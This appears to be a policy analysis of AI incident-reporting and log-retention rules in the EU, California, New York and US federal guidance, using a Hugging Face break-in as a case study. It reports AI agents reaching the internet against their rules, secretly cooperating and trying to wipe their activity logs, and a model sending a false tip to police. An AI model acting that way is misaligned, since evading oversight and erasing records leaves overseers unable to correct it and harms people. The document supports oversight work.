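After a serious incident, the signatory must document when it began and ended, the chain of events, the model's role and the harm. The analysis of causes should cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The signatory must keep these records for at least five years. First reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. Updates are due at least every four weeks,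 and the final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

The five-year rule requires companies to keep the incident file, but not the ordinary transcripts from before anyone noticed a problem. A company that deletes prompts after thirty days could comply fully and have nothing from that period. The required analysis of inputs and outputs does give companies some reason to keep transcripts, since a signatory with no logs would have to explain a thin report. Near misses enter the file only as part of a pattern that the company can reasonably connect with a serious incident.

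### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

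The law does not require anyone to keep activity logs. Its retention rule applies to published safety documents: a developer that redacts part of one, for instance to protect a trade secret, must keep the redacted information for five years. An incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

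Large developers could still create a duty for themselves to keep records. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can face a penalty of up to $1 million for not following it. A promise in the framework to keep transcripts for a year would therefore be enforceable. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so a cautious lawyer might advise against promising a specific period.

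SB 53 also protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally. Employees who report a harmless oddity can't count on the same protection, even though the oddity may be the first sign of something worse.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have helped investigators far more, because it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would have had to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's, and the final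 version does not appear to include those requirements or any general duty to keep activity logs.

### The ten voluntary US practices

The federal guidance of October 2026 deals more directly with evidence. The fifth of its ten practices is to "collect, retain, and analyze evidence". NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance calls for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write a report afterwards.

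The agencies place the fifth practice in the "respond" stage, after preparation and detection. A company that first thinks about evidence then has only what its earlier settings happened to save. Some of the preparatory practices can help. The agencies recommend that companies set criteria for incidents and near misses in advance, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report trouble. A drill could include finding the transcript of a particular run from three months earlier, which would quickly show whether the logs were usable.

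The agencies also advise companies to use single-use infrastructure where possible and to build ways to terminate an agent quickly. Both are sensible for containment, but they can destroy evidence if engineers apply them carelessly. As with any temporary container, the company has to copy the logs out while the agent is running.

The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system causes the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. Security teams usually collect evidence about the target, such as logins and network traffic. They also need the AI system's instructions and reasoning to explain a control incident.

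The NSA's announcement of the guidance (NSA, 2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the guidance counts them whether or not they affect anyone outside. A company that relied on the announcement might not save the records of an agent that broke its restrictions inside a test environment. The NSA also urged all organisations that use super intelligence to adopt the practices, a much larger audience than the guidance addresses.

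NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces Internal Report 8621, which presents the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work, along with information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. It also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

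### The Justice Department's "reliable account"

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors how to assess companies' use of super intelligence. The guidance covers companies that "develop, deploy, or use" it (Department of Justice, 2026). Robinson points out that the guidance uses a broad legal definition of AI, which can include ordinary business software. The guidance therefore covers many companies that the state laws and the AI Act's rules on logs leave out.

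According to Robinson, prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and of the instructions, decisions, warnings and human actions involved. An accident investigator needs the same kind of account. If the caterer's vendor were an American company under investigation, the instructions would include the kitchen manager's request and the system prompt. The engineer's cut would be a decision, the cook's complaint a warning, and closing the ticket an action. The account would need all of these as well as the agent's order, so a log of the model's outputs alone would not be enough.

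The memorandum includes questions for prosecutors to ask, such as whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) quotes another question from it, whether the company can preserve evidence when an investigation or a duty to preserve it arises. A company usually does this with a legal hold, an instruction to suspend deletion. If the AI provider deletes prompts after thirty days, the vendor has to learn of the accident, realise that the provider has relevant data and deliver the hold before the prompts are deleted.

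Prosecutors should also ask whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether it kept other evidence. A hospital might reasonably keep patients' data away from an AI provider while storing a full log on its own servers. A company would find zero data retention harder to defend if it let an agent spend money and kept no log of its own. The memorandum is less clear about a company that deleted its records early to comply with privacy law, and Robinson thinks prosecutors' treatment of such choices is worth watching.

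The guidance creates "no new legal obligations", and the department does not require a particular recordkeeping procedure. Prosecutors will apply the guidance only if they are already investigating a company, for example when deciding whether to bring charges. Under most statutes, poor records or weak controls are not crimes in themselves. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that prosecutors may give credit to a sound programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem early enough to fix and report it. A company can't easily prove early detection without dated records, so the guidance partly offsets the usual legal incentive to keep few.

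Nobody yet knows which records prosecutors will accept as reliable. OpenAI could give a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident, but the transcripts lacked times for individual actions and some activity was missing. A prosecutor might find that adequate, or might ask why a company with OpenAI's resources had not recorded the time of each command. Until there are some cases, lawyers will probably give their clients different advice.

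### How the rules applied to the Hugging Face incident

According to GovAI, California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. SB 53's definitions suggest this was because the break-in caused none of the harm required for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury resulting from access to or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event.

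Whether the episode fits the fourth kind is more arguable. This kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents cooperated in secret, and some tried to wipe their recent activity. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. Officials could reasonably have decided either way on whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

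OpenAI notified the EU's authorities, though it isn't clear that it had to. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an experimental model caused most of the damage. The Commission treats development as part of a model's life if the company later sells the model, but OpenAI deactivated this one after the incident. If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches did apply, and the clock started when the two companies matched their evidence on 20 July, a first report was due by 25 July.

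The notification did not guarantee a thorough investigation. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent inquiry or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. An outside investigation did take place, but it was voluntary.

The October guidance would have given the clearest answer if it had existed earlier in the year. Agents reached the internet against the rules on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI saw cases of this at about the same time. That looks like a control incident, or at least a near miss, even though nobody outside the company had been harmed. A company that followed the guidance would have started collecting evidence more than six weeks before the break-in. It might also have found the message board's other users while their notes were still on the server.

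California's SB 53 covers internal use of models but sets a very high threshold for harm. The EU's threshold is lower, but its rules may not apply to a model that never goes on sale. An unreleased model that does moderate damage could therefore fall outside both, even though the most dangerous new behaviour may appear first in unreleased models.

### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

Several of the seven recommendations GovAI published on 18 September 2026 address these gaps. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, and it calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, regulators would check that they had done so, and other companies would learn the lessons. The remaining recommendations concern better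 ways to identify agents, safe harbours for early reports, and rules on which data developers must preserve.

Requiring companies to report near misses would help most with identifying precursors, but companies can also object most strongly to the burden of doing so. If each report takes ten hours to investigate and write, a developer with 1,000 near misses a year needs about six full-time staff. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that. A vendor with 20 near misses and a handful of engineers would lose five working weeks, which might persuade it to stop looking for near misses. The requirement could reasonably start with the largest developers and let smaller companies report voluntarily.

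The term "near miss" is also vague. NIST, NSA and CISA define it partly by whether an event created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident, and people judge foreseeability differently once they know the outcome. Two engineers could look at the same note on a package server in May and disagree in good faith about whether it met the definition. A regulator could reduce the problem by listing observable events, much like a company's own escalation criteria. Such a list would miss new kinds of failure, so companies would still need a way to report something that merely looked odd.

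Hoefer raises a different objection, that a candid report helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A safe harbour would ease this fear, within the limits described earlier. Reporting deadlines that run from discovery can also allow long delays. An Anthropic model sent its false tip to Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A company in that position could meet a 15-day deadline even though the police had waited more than two months. Wider reporting duties would therefore work better if developers also had to search their records regularly.

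New York's Department of Financial Services also supports better identification of agents. On 3 December it asked companies how they distinguish an agent's action from a customer's, and how they document the agent's reasoning and the customer's permission. Robinson reports that answers are due by 16 February 2027. Microsoft is testing a system that gives agents on employees' computers their own identities, so that a log can show whether the agent or the employee requested access. By default, Microsoft keeps those sign-in and audit logs for seven days on its free tier and 30 days on paid ones, so they may be deleted before anyone needs them.

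The recommendation to specify which data developers must preserve would do the most to prevent records from going missing. Existing rules tend to set a retention period without specifying what the records must contain, as Article 19 does, or describe an aim without setting a period, as the Justice Department does. A usable rule would need to specify both the contents and the period. For example, it could require large developers to keep the inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions, times and identifiers of every agent run, including runs in training and evaluation, for a year, subject to privacy law.

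Applying such a rule to every company would be expensive, as US federal agencies' trouble with their withdrawn logging rule suggests. The cost would be easier to justify for a few large developers, whose training and evaluation runs contain little customer data. A fixed list of required records would also go out of date. A list written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably have left out agents' memory and the messages agents send one another. Regulators would therefore need to revise the list every year or two, and after any major incident that the required records failed to explain.
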